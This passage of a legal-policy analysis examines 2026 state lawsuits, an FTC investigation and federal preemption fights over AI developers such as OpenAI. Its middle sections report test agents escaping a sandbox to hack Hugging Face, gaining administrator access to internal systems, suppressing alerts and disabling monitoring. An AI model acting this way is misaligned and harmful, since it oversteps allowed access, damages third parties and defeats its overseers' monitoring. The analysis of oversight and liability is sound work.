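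A letter can't force a company to test anything, but it can help a later lawsuit by making it harder for the company to say it didn't know about the problem. In Florida, for example, the state can collect civil penalties only if a company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

Kentucky sued Character.AI a month after the letter. Bloomberg Government calls it the first state lawsuit over chatbot harm. By June 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI, which said it was cooperating (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

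### Florida sues over ChatGPT

Florida's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its ten counts include violations of the state's unfair-practices statute, negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

Florida alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made teenagers dependent on it. Meanwhile, OpenAI told parents that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default." The state also objects to advertisements that recommended the chatbot for running a large farm or managing healthcare without mentioning that it makes mistakes. These are fairly ordinary deception claims, since the state can compare what OpenAI told customers with what the product did.

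OpenAI disputes this account. It said its models had repeatedly encouraged the two alleged gunmen in the complaint to seek real-world support, according to an Associated Press story carried by Action News Jax. In a statement quoted in Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026), the company cited its protections for minors, including a tool that predicts users' ages and a more protective version for anyone whose age is in doubt.

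Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable. It alleges that he chooses which ChatGPT features go into production, and that he pushed out GPT-4o without a sufficient safety review. If a court accepted this theory, an executive who overruled the safety staff to meet a launch date would risk his own money as well as the company's. That might discourage a rushed launch more than a fine that a large company can easily pay.

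The defective-design count resembles an unfairness case. Florida argues that ChatGPT is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, that its dangers outweigh its benefits, and that OpenAI could have built a safer chatbot. The state includes human extinction among the dangers and says the defendants themselves have warned about it. That is a weak argument against ChatGPT, because few people who worry about extinction expect this product to cause it.

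Product liability also comes too late for an official who wants to prevent a launch. Florida alleges that ChatGPT is defective when it "leaves Defendants' control," which an unreleased model has not done. The state asks for permanent orders against the practices it calls unlawful, including misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. It also seeks damages and up to $10,000 for each willful violation. None of these requests would specifically prevent OpenAI from training or releasing a new model.

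In September, a federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI back to state court, as Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports. Florida had cited the federal children's privacy law, but only to show that OpenAI's data collection was unfair under state law. The judge found that "complete preemption," which turns certain state claims into federal ones, did not apply. The decision settled which court would hear the case, but OpenAI may still be able to argue that federal law overrides some of Florida's claims.

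### Florida asks for a halt to development

Florida then asked for much more in a September 28 motion for a temporary injunction, described in *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The state wants the judge to bar OpenAI, while the case continues, from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. It also wants OpenAI to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and to stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

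Florida bases its request about new models on a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, including the July attack on Hugging Face, an attack on the RubyGems coding service, attempts to break into US government websites, and access to an Australian portal for Medicare statistics. The motion also cites a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the incidents vary in severity and that most of those investigated so far have no known real-world victims.

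Florida also argues in its motion that OpenAI's leaders, by calling for AI development to slow down, "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." According to Walker and Lotz, OpenAI had also recently paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. That decision makes it harder for the company to argue that any pause would be ruinous. But a judge might see the voluntary pause as a reason not to order one, as happened when Traffic Jam Events stopped its deceptive mailings. OpenAI replied that it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company." A company can sensibly support a slowdown for everyone while opposing one that applies only to itself.

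A more basic problem with the motion is that the complaint is about ChatGPT. Judges generally use temporary injunctions to protect people from the conduct at issue in a lawsuit until they decide the case. A chatbot's advice to a teenager has little to do with whether an experimental model can escape from a test environment. Florida could reduce the mismatch by amending its complaint to include the agents.

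It would also have to explain what "independent safety guardrails" are. Otherwise, OpenAI could hire an outside company to approve its safeguards and claim to have complied. The judge would have no obvious way to decide whether that company was independent enough or the safeguards strong enough. The appeals court struck down the order against LabMD for this kind of vagueness.

An order about development would also affect people outside Florida. OpenAI can offer Floridians a different version of ChatGPT, but it can't train a frontier model only for the other 49 states, so a county judge would effectively be deciding whether anyone gets the model. A judge could still issue the order, but would probably want strong evidence of a danger to Floridians first.

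However, Florida's statute lets a court stop anyone who is "otherwise likely to violate" it, and past escapes make future ones easier to predict. The state has a better case for an order requiring OpenAI to secure its tests than for one stopping development. More than two months after Florida filed the motion, no ruling had become public, and OpenAI had continued to release models.

### Eight more states

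On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and the group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who joined litigation against Meta in 2023, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion, so that people would trust it and keep talking. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others. They also say OpenAI misled consumers by presenting ChatGPT as safe without adequately disclosing these risks.

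Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, criticized Altman for saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. "We refuse to accept that," she said (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). But the federal unfairness test allows some harm if the benefits outweigh it. Altman's remark is probably more useful in a deception case, because a company that expects its product to do some harm should be careful about calling it safe.

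Arkansas sued eight OpenAI companies in a 73-page complaint based on the state's deceptive-practices and children's privacy laws (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). The state is asking for damages, refunds for users and a fine of $10,000 per violation, which would double if the victim was elderly or disabled.

The complaint also discusses cases in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments. One requested order would bar OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirmed that its safeguards worked. A second would bar it from building models that improve themselves until it showed that they would act in line with human values.

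The first order could work if it specified what the monitors should check. For example, they could try to get out of the test environment themselves, or see whether an alarm goes off when an agent reaches the internet. But a ban on all testing would prevent OpenAI from finding out whether a model is dangerous, which is what officials most need to know. The monitors might also need to run a model to see whether the safeguards could contain it. It would be better to prohibit only tests that lack specific protections.

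The second order could last indefinitely, because researchers have no accepted way to prove that a model will act in line with human values, and people disagree about what those values are. Arkansas would also need to connect the ban to its legal claims. False statements about a chatbot's safety more easily justify an order to correct those statements than a ban on a different kind of model. The connection would be stronger if the state proved that OpenAI had lied about how it controls its experiments.

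OpenAI responded to the eight suits by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter limits. These changes may help the company resist an order about the chatbot, but they do not address Arkansas's complaints about its agents.

Financial liability may put more pressure on OpenAI than any of the proposed orders. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on a blog that tracks AI litigation, counts about 80 injury and state lawsuits against the company, in addition to 29 copyright cases. It discusses the possibility of bankruptcy and notes that Meta had recently agreed to a $16.7 billion settlement over social media addiction. A company facing claims of that size has a good reason to delay a product that might lead to more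 of them. This incentive is weaker for a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the company has to lose.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The California suit begins with an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, that OpenAI admits its agents carried out. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to be isolated from the outside world. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21 and said that its agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

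The California Attorney General alleges that hundreds of agents coordinated their actions in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company days later. He also says that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models while experimenting with them. This can be reasonable, because testers can learn little about how well a model could carry out a cyberattack if it refuses to attempt one. But removing the safeguards makes a secure sandbox more important.

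California's most damaging allegation is that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. If California can prove this, OpenAI will be in much the same position as Wyndham was after its first data breach. OpenAI could still argue that it didn't expect this particular attack, but it would struggle to argue that an escape was unforeseeable.

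According to the complaint, OpenAI and others later found similar attacks on collections of software code, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health information. The state also alleges that experimental agents gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems. It says OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

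That number is a reason to doubt that the July incident was a freak accident, but it doesn't show how dangerous the other incidents were. An agent briefly reaching a website it was told to avoid is very different from hundreds of agents attacking a company. A judge would need to know what happened in each incident, how quickly OpenAI noticed, and whether it fixed the weakness before running more tests.

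According to Boone, the complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This matters because an injunction is meant to prevent future harm. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since July, but the state can cite the October report as evidence that they are still inadequate.

### California's case against unsafe testing

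When Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the suit, he said, "Don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). He compared AI models to cars and toys. No California law states the rule so simply, and the state is trying to reach the same result by combining the UCL with public nuisance law.

OpenAI told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes. In the deception part of its case, California says these statements were misleading and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The state has a clear set of facts to prove here, but OpenAI could respond by describing its tests more accurately and continuing to run them.

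The other part challenges the tests themselves. It is more ambitious because nobody had bought the experimental models, and the harm to Hugging Face did not come from a product OpenAI had sold it. The UCL requires a business practice, and testing a model that a company hopes to sell is probably one in the ordinary sense. It is harder to say what makes a test unfair when it endangers strangers rather than customers or competitors.

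OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. That is not a strong defense. In a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm, Judge Learned Hand found the tugs' owners at fault for not providing working radios, even though few other owners did, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. OpenAI would have a stronger defense if it showed that it used the best protections available at the time. If every lab has the same problem, the state can also argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack.

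California could have trouble making the penalties large. At the UCL's maximum of $2,500 per violation, 80 losses of control would cost OpenAI $200,000. Counting each misled customer as a violation would make the total far larger, but it would punish the company more for its safety claims than for its tests.

Boone reports that California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from its risky practices. The experimental models had no paying users, so the state would have to identify profits elsewhere. It could argue that the tests helped OpenAI build later products, or that customers chose OpenAI because they believed its promises about safety. Profits of either kind would be hard to calculate but could be much larger than the penalties.

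### What California has asked the court to do

The title of California's complaint lists abatement (an order to end a nuisance), an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. Boone says the state wants OpenAI to change its business practices, and Barmann says it wants the company to stop risky activities with its models. Neither describes a request to halt the training or release of a particular model, or a motion for a preliminary injunction like Florida's.

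Without a preliminary injunction, OpenAI can keep training, testing and releasing models until the case ends, which could take years. California obtained one against Uber and Lyft in about three months. It may have chosen not to seek one against OpenAI because it still lacks much of the evidence about the incidents, or because a narrow order to secure the tests seems easier to win after a full trial. It could still request one later.

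California says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to provide details about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. OpenAI had already admitted the attack that the state was investigating, yet about two months after the investigation became public, the state still said it lacked basic facts. An official with only three weeks before a launch, and no attack to investigate, would probably learn even less.

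California's lawsuit could make OpenAI's testing more transparent even if the state eventually loses. Once a case begins, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. But the state might not get the testing records until after OpenAI has replaced the models they describe.

### What public nuisance adds

A public nuisance is something that unreasonably interferes with a right the public shares, such as the right to use a road or breathe clean air. In California, it must affect a community or a considerable number of people, though it doesn't have to affect them all equally. Officials can ask a court to order whoever is responsible to end it. A factory that fills a town with smoke is the traditional example.

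Nuisance law avoids one of the main problems with using unfair-practices law against a dangerous model, because the victims don't have to be consumers. Hugging Face did not need to buy anything from OpenAI, and neither would a town that lost electricity because an agent attacked its power company. The state also doesn't need to find a misleading statement. It would still have a nuisance claim, though not a deception claim, if OpenAI had openly announced that its sandboxes were insecure and then run the same tests.

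The remedy is also broader. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a finding that three companies had created a public nuisance decades earlier by promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The remedy was a fund to find and remove the paint. A similar order against an AI developer might require it to pay for repairing computers that its agents had compromised and for better containment.

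Courts can sometimes stop a nuisance before it happens, which is the most useful feature of nuisance law for someone trying to prevent harm. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order closing a chemical-waste landfill in the village of Wilsonville, even though the landfill had state permits and the chemicals had not yet injured anyone. The site was above an abandoned coal mine, and experts testified that the ground could sink and let the waste escape. The company had to dig up the waste and remove it.

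The Illinois judges wanted a high probability of substantial harm, which would be difficult to show for a single, unlikely AI catastrophe. One of them, Justice Ryan, wrote separately that courts should accept a lower probability when the possible harm is more severe. This closely resembles the disagreement over "likely to cause" in Section 5. Nuisance law doesn't settle it, but judges have more freedom to follow Ryan's approach there because they developed much of this law themselves, rather than interpreting a single word chosen by Congress.

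California judges don't have to follow Wilsonville, an Illinois decision, and AI is harder to predict than a landfill. The Wilsonville experts could examine the soil, the mine and the chemicals, but an expert on an AI model has to predict how it will behave in situations the tests may not have included, and what its developer or users will do with it.

OpenAI could also argue that nobody interfered with a public right. Hugging Face's servers are private property, and breaking into them may be a crime or a civil wrong without being a public nuisance. California seems to answer that the danger extends to any computer connected to the internet. That argument is more persuasive if the state can show repeated attacks on unrelated victims than if most of the 80 incidents stayed inside OpenAI.

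Courts have disagreed about how far to extend nuisance law to modern businesses. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers because it didn't think nuisance law covered the sale of lawful products. That reasoning would be a bigger problem for Florida, which calls ChatGPT itself a public nuisance, than for California, whose case concerns something OpenAI did on its own computers. A company that keeps control of a dangerous activity looks more like the owner of a smoky factory than like a company that has sold a product.

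Nuisance law also has no simple rule for deciding which risks are unreasonable. A judge may weigh the harm against the usefulness of the activity, and OpenAI will say that tests make AI safer, which is true of tests in general. The state's best reply is that a better sandbox would preserve nearly all of that benefit, which is similar to EPIC's 2024 argument about missing precautions.

### What each outcome would mean for the next model

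If California wins, it will have shown that a developer can break the law while testing a model that nobody outside the company is supposed to use. This would help officials act before a model is released to customers. A court could order a developer to secure its sandbox, monitor its agents around the clock and stop a test when an alarm goes off.

It would not show that officials can act before anything has gone wrong. California's evidence includes a victim, an admission by OpenAI and dozens of other incidents. An attorney general who sued a developer with a clean record would have to rely on weaknesses in its security and on what had happened at OpenAI, and the judge would have to predict the harm. That evidence could be enough if the developer used a similar sandbox and had ignored advice to fix it, because after July no frontier developer could say such an attack was unimaginable.

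A win in the trial court also wouldn't bind other judges. California would need a published decision from an appeals court to do that, which would take longer. By then OpenAI and its rivals would probably be testing much more capable models, possibly in ways the original order did not anticipate.

Even a complete victory in the Hugging Face case would give officials only limited help in blocking a launch, because California alleges that OpenAI failed to contain its models during testing. A developer could contain a model perfectly during testing, discover that it is extremely good at cyberattacks, and still release it to the public with weak safeguards. To stop that release, an official would need to prove that criminals are likely to misuse the model.

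The effect of a loss for the state would depend on the court's reasons. If the court decided that internal testing is not a practice the UCL covers, or that cyberattacks on private companies do not affect a public right, officials would find it much harder to use those laws against unreleased models in California. If it found instead that OpenAI had taken reasonable precautions or had since fixed the problem, another attorney general could still bring a case with stronger facts.

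A settlement would create no precedent and would not bind OpenAI's competitors, but it might affect the company's next model sooner than a court ruling would. OpenAI could agree to let outsiders inspect its sandboxes, to report every escape promptly, and to notify the state before its riskiest tests. These terms are more specific than any a judge is likely to write, and OpenAI could not easily call them vague after negotiating them.

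In 2025 Bonta allowed OpenAI to restructure after it signed a binding agreement that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. The agreement did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face less than a year later. An internal committee can only act on what the company notices, and California says OpenAI didn't notice that its agents had escaped. A new settlement would probably need outside inspectors who can stop a test themselves.

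## Who decides whether the powers are used

Ten states sued OpenAI in 2026 while the FTC was still investigating, and no law requires the FTC to go further. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs for lethal injection. The Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. If the FTC declined to stop a dangerous model, a citizen could complain but could not force the agency to sue.

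A few officials decide whether to use these powers. The President can now remove FTC commissioners at will. He has no such power over state attorneys general, but the White House has been trying to limit what states can do about AI.

### From deregulation to investigation

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which treated regulation mainly as an obstacle to American leadership in AI. The plan called for a review of FTC investigations begun under President Biden, to make sure none relied on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation." It also called for the FTC's existing orders to be reviewed by the same standard and modified or canceled where appropriate. The review covered the 2023 investigation of OpenAI, which had produced no public case in two years, and led the FTC to cancel its order against Rytr.

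The FTC still did some work on AI. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. But the orders were for a study of products already on the market.

A year later the agency was investigating the safety of frontier models. On September 30, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that an FTC spokesperson had confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on July 21, so that disclosure cannot have prompted it. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

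Between the Action Plan and the investigation, Section 5 stayed the same and Andrew Ferguson remained chairman, but the news about AI agents changed, and so did the administration's attitude to it. The policy moved this far in fourteen months without a new law, so it can presumably move back as easily.

Ferguson's position is unclear. Walker reports that he said AI companies were trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. Two weeks later, Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that he had echoed the view that companies should not release unsafe AI systems. He could hold both views, since a company can exaggerate a danger for commercial reasons and still sell something dangerous.

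"Unsafe systems should not be released" is a much simpler rule than the unfairness or deception test. If Ferguson asked a judge to stop a launch, the developer's lawyers would probably begin by quoting his 2024 statement that Congress had not given the FTC power to regulate AI.

### What the FTC has asked for

The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. Each was more than 50 pages long, compared with 20 for the one OpenAI received in 2023. Curi's source said the FTC wanted documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

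With information on those subjects, the agency could prepare several kinds of case. It could compare the marketing with the incident records to look for deceptive claims about safety. The records of incidents and safeguards could support an unfairness case, particularly if a company knew about a weakness and didn't fix it. A broken privacy promise might justify an order to delete a model. It is too early to tell which of these, if any, the FTC has in mind, and its request is so broad that it may not have decided yet.

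On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received demands too, but gave no details, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Testimony could matter more than documents in a case about a future model, because a system card only gives test results, while an executive under oath has to say what the company expected to happen after release and why it went ahead with the release.

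The demands reached Anthropic's executives on the day the company began pitching its shares to investors. Anthropic had warned in its filing that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. An investigation can affect a model without any court order, because a company that expects the FTC to read its test results has a reason to improve them first.

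On September 28, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did poorly in safety tests. The FTC's investigation was already under way, but the public record doesn't show whether it influenced the decision. OpenAI was also facing lawsuits and bad publicity, and may have just followed its own standards.

The FTC's interest in METR is more awkward. Curi reports that the agency planned to send demands to third-party AI organizations later. Those demands wouldn't necessarily imply suspicion, because the FTC can also demand evidence from witnesses, and METR would be an obvious one because it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. But a small nonprofit may find a long legal demand expensive to answer. If evaluators conclude that finding a problem leads to legal bills, officials could lose some of the people best able to tell a judge that a model is dangerous.

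### Ferguson's second job

On October 4 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's approach to AI. A few days earlier he had told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." Ferguson is one of the force's four leaders, along with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon technology official; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

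Reports differ on the leaders' titles. Curi calls Ferguson a co-chair, and Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, similarly describes Ferguson and Clayton as leading the group. But Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, calls Clayton the chair and Michael a vice chair.

According to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, the Force has no statutory authority or budget and answers to Trump and his chief of staff. In early October, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the Force announced that every AI company must report such incidents immediately and fix them. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate delay, but it is unclear what they could do about a company that delayed.

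Of the leaders, Ferguson has the most obvious way to act, because the FTC can investigate a company and sue it for deceiving consumers. Several of the companies signed a one-page safety accord at the White House the day before they learned of the FTC's investigation from the press. The accord has no penalties, and Trump has called it "morally binding." But if a company advertised that it was following the accord and then ignored it, the FTC could bring the same kind of deception case it has brought over privacy policies. The company would argue that it made its promise to the President and that customers didn't rely on it.

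The two jobs also conflict. The Force wants companies to warn the government early about breaches and escapes, and Michael is supposed to build the reporting system. A company might hesitate to send a frank report to a group whose leaders include the man investigating it. It might also hope that cooperating with the Force would soften the FTC's case. Ferguson could reduce both problems by stating publicly whether the FTC may use these reports as evidence and whether prompt reporting earns more lenient treatment.

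The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It agreed to commission a report on risks, including "model control and accountability," but did not discuss new laws or rules. It also has to reconcile Cabinet factions that *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes as fiercely divided. Until it does, a developer can't be sure whether the government would welcome a lawsuit to stop a launch or quietly discourage one.

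### Presidential control of the FTC

Congress designed the FTC to be partly independent of the White House. The commission has five seats, and no party may hold more than three. Commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law allowed the President to remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, after President Roosevelt fired a commissioner whose views he disliked.

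In March 2025 Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any of those failings. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court paused the order reinstating her and took up the case.

Slaughter lost in the Supreme Court, which decided *Trump v. Slaughter* 6–3 on June 29, 2026. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power" because it writes binding rules, judges cases and sues in federal court. The Constitution gives executive power to the President, so in Roberts's view the President must be able to fire the people who use it. The Court overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. It did not extend the ruling to the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their protection from being fired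 in a separate decision that day.

Trump had already claimed some of this control in a February 2025 executive order, which barred executive branch officials, including those at independent agencies, from advancing a legal position that contradicted his or the Attorney General's. If the President decided that "likely to cause" does not cover a small chance of a catastrophe, that would become the FTC's position too, and he could now fire a commissioner for objecting.

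*Slaughter* could make it easier to stop a launch. The FTC's commissioners have to authorize a lawsuit, and an official with three weeks before a release can't wait for them to finish a long argument. A President convinced that a model was dangerous could press for a vote the same day. Voters would also know whom to blame if the FTC did nothing, which resembles Roberts's argument that officials answer to the public through the President.

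The President's control over the FTC could just as easily prevent a case. Suppose the FTC's staff has strong evidence against a model, but the President sees its developer as important to competition with China. Before 2025 a majority of commissioners could have sued anyway, but now the President can fire them first. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, called the decision "grievously wrong" and said it turned the President's duty to carry out the law into a license to defy it.

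A President could also use the FTC against a company he dislikes. Anthropic has warned of disproportionate scrutiny, but that is its own view, and OpenAI received a similar demand for documents. Still, the mere suspicion of a political motive could weaken a good case, because the developer could claim retaliation, as Media Matters did.

Control over appointments can also remove dissent from the FTC. All the remaining commissioners are Republicans, and NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) points out that nothing now stops a President from leaving the other party's seats empty. Commissioners from the minority party rarely won votes, but they published dissents, and when the FTC reversed itself in Rytr, it took most of its reasoning from two of those dissents. Without minority commissioners, the FTC could stop a launch, or decline to, with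 nobody inside the agency publicly arguing against the decision.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could respond by taking back some of the FTC's powers, requiring a minimum number of commissioners for any action, or requiring more than a simple majority. If the commission is balanced, a supermajority rule would let the minority party block politically motivated cases, but it would also make an emergency lawsuit harder to authorize. The bill would need the President's signature or enough votes in Congress to override a veto.

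A President can choose the commissioners and tell them which cases to bring, but the FTC still has to prove the same things, and a judge still decides whether a release is likely to violate Section 5. Presidential control is therefore a better safeguard against an overeager FTC than it might seem, because a bad case can fail in court. However, nobody gets to review a case that the FTC should have brought but didn't.

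### Executive Order 14365 and "truthful outputs"

State attorneys general don't work for the President. If they think the FTC is too timid, they can sue under their states' statutes, unless federal law preempts those statutes.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which is meant to replace differing state AI laws with a single, lightly regulated national market. A President cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump instead directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. The order targets laws written for AI, not general consumer protection statutes such as California's UCL.

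It also gave the FTC ninety days, until March 11, 2026, to explain when Section 5 preempts a state law that makes developers change the "truthful outputs" of their models. The FTC didn't propose its statement on AI accuracy until July 1.

The theory works roughly as follows. Suppose an employer buys an AI tool that ranks job applicants, and a state requires the developer to prevent discriminatory results. The developer adjusts the rankings to comply. The employer doesn't know about the adjustment and thinks it is seeing the model's best ranking, so it has been misled about something important. If the state requires what Section 5 forbids, the developer cannot obey both laws, and federal law prevails.

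The theory is weak because a developer could obey both laws by adjusting the rankings and telling the employer it did so. The theory also assumes that the original rankings were truthful. If the model learned from an employer that had rarely promoted women, its unadjusted rankings might accurately reflect that history but poorly predict who would do the job well.

Even some people who want a national standard criticize the FTC's argument. TechFreedom favors preemption by Congress, but its objection about encyclopedias raises a fair concern about the consequences of the FTC's theory. If Section 5 makes the FTC responsible for whether a chatbot's answers are true, a future commission with different politics could use the same power to demand different answers.

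Even in final form, a policy statement would not settle whether Section 5 overrides state law. It describes how the FTC reads the law, but it doesn't bind judges. Section 5 has no clause that expressly overrides state consumer law, and states have enforced their own versions alongside it for decades. A developer could cite the statement, but a court would have to decide for itself whether state law conflicts with Section 5.

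The theory would do little to protect a developer from an order against a launch. A judge who forbids a release does not require the model to say anything false. An order to make a chatbot refuse to help with cyberattacks does not either, since a refusal is not a false answer. Calling SB 53's disclosure rules deceptive would also be odd. The Justice Department's task force is a bigger threat to SB 53 because it can use other arguments, such as that one state is regulating commerce nationwide.

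### What Congress might leave to the states

Congress could override state laws directly, and it has tried. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI. EPIC and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July.

Later bills face the same drafting problem as a compromise that circulated just before the Senate vote. The compromise would have shortened the moratorium to five years and spared general laws, expressly including those on unfair or deceptive practices, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Ordinary fraud cases would easily have passed that test, but an order that kept a frontier model off the market for six months would probably have led to years of argument about whether the burden was undue.

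The White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 made a similar distinction. They would let states keep enforcing general laws, including consumer protection laws, against AI companies, but would stop states from regulating AI development or penalizing developers for what other people do with their models. Under those terms, an attorney general could still sue over a false safety claim. A case about likely misuse by criminals would probably fail, and Arkansas's request to control how OpenAI tests its models might fail too.

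The draft Senate bill of September 2026 would override state AI laws. A general statute such as the UCL is not an AI law in the ordinary sense, since it also applies to gyms and car dealers. But a developer could argue that the UCL becomes one when a judge uses it to set testing requirements for frontier models. Unless the bill clearly addressed this, courts would have to decide whether it overrides a statute or only certain uses of it.

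If Congress overrides state AI laws but leaves general ones in place, unfair-practices law would become the states' main tool against a dangerous model. It would also become weaker, because without SB 53 companies could publish fewer promises for an attorney general to enforce, and officials would have to rely more on subpoenas and employees willing to talk.

Procedural details could matter as much as the scope of preemption. If states had to give the FTC thirty days' notice, as TechFreedom proposed, a state that learned of a launch three weeks in advance would still be waiting when the model came out. Any such notice requirement would need an emergency exception, like those in the notice rules of New York, Massachusetts and Texas.

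### One enforcer or many

Without preemption, a developer that wants to release a risky model has to worry about several kinds of enforcer:

| Enforcer | Who controls the decision | Main difficulty before a launch |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Commissioners whom the President can fire | May lack permission or the will to sue |
| State attorneys general | Voters, in 43 states | Often lack inside information |
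| California's district attorneys and some city and county lawyers | Mostly local voters and officials | Fewer staff and less technical help |
| Private plaintiffs under the UCL | The plaintiffs themselves | Must have lost money or property |

Private plaintiffs can also sue. Walker reports that a public interest law group sued OpenAI on September 29 over the Hugging Face attack, weeks before California did. But private plaintiffs must show a financial loss, which is hard to do when nobody has used the model.

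Having many enforcers makes it less likely that all of them will ignore a danger. If they decide independently, no single election, donor or phone call can stop them all from suing. For example, if fifty attorneys general each had an independent 10 percent chance of suing over a dangerous model, the chance that at least one would sue would be 99.5 percent.

The same arithmetic applies to mistaken lawsuits. If each of the fifty attorneys general has only a 2 percent chance of wrongly suing over a safe model, the chance that at least one will is about 64 percent. Whether the developer has to defend itself depends on the most alarmed attorney general, whose alarm may reflect poor judgment. Even if the developer wins nearly every case, the litigation might delay it by months.

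Neither calculation is realistic, because attorneys general copy each other. Eight of them sued OpenAI on the same day with similar allegations. All ten states that sued in 2026 chose OpenAI, which suggests they react to the same publicity rather than assess each company separately. A less famous developer with worse safeguards might not have been sued.

The 2026 cases offer less support for the fear that enforcement will simply follow party lines. Republican attorneys general in eight of the ten states sued a leading American AI company while a Republican President was trying to restrain state regulation of AI. Democrats brought the other two cases. Politics may still have affected the timing, since nine of the ten suits came before the November elections. It may also have affected what the states asked for, because a request to halt all development is more likely to make headlines than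 a request to fix a sandbox.

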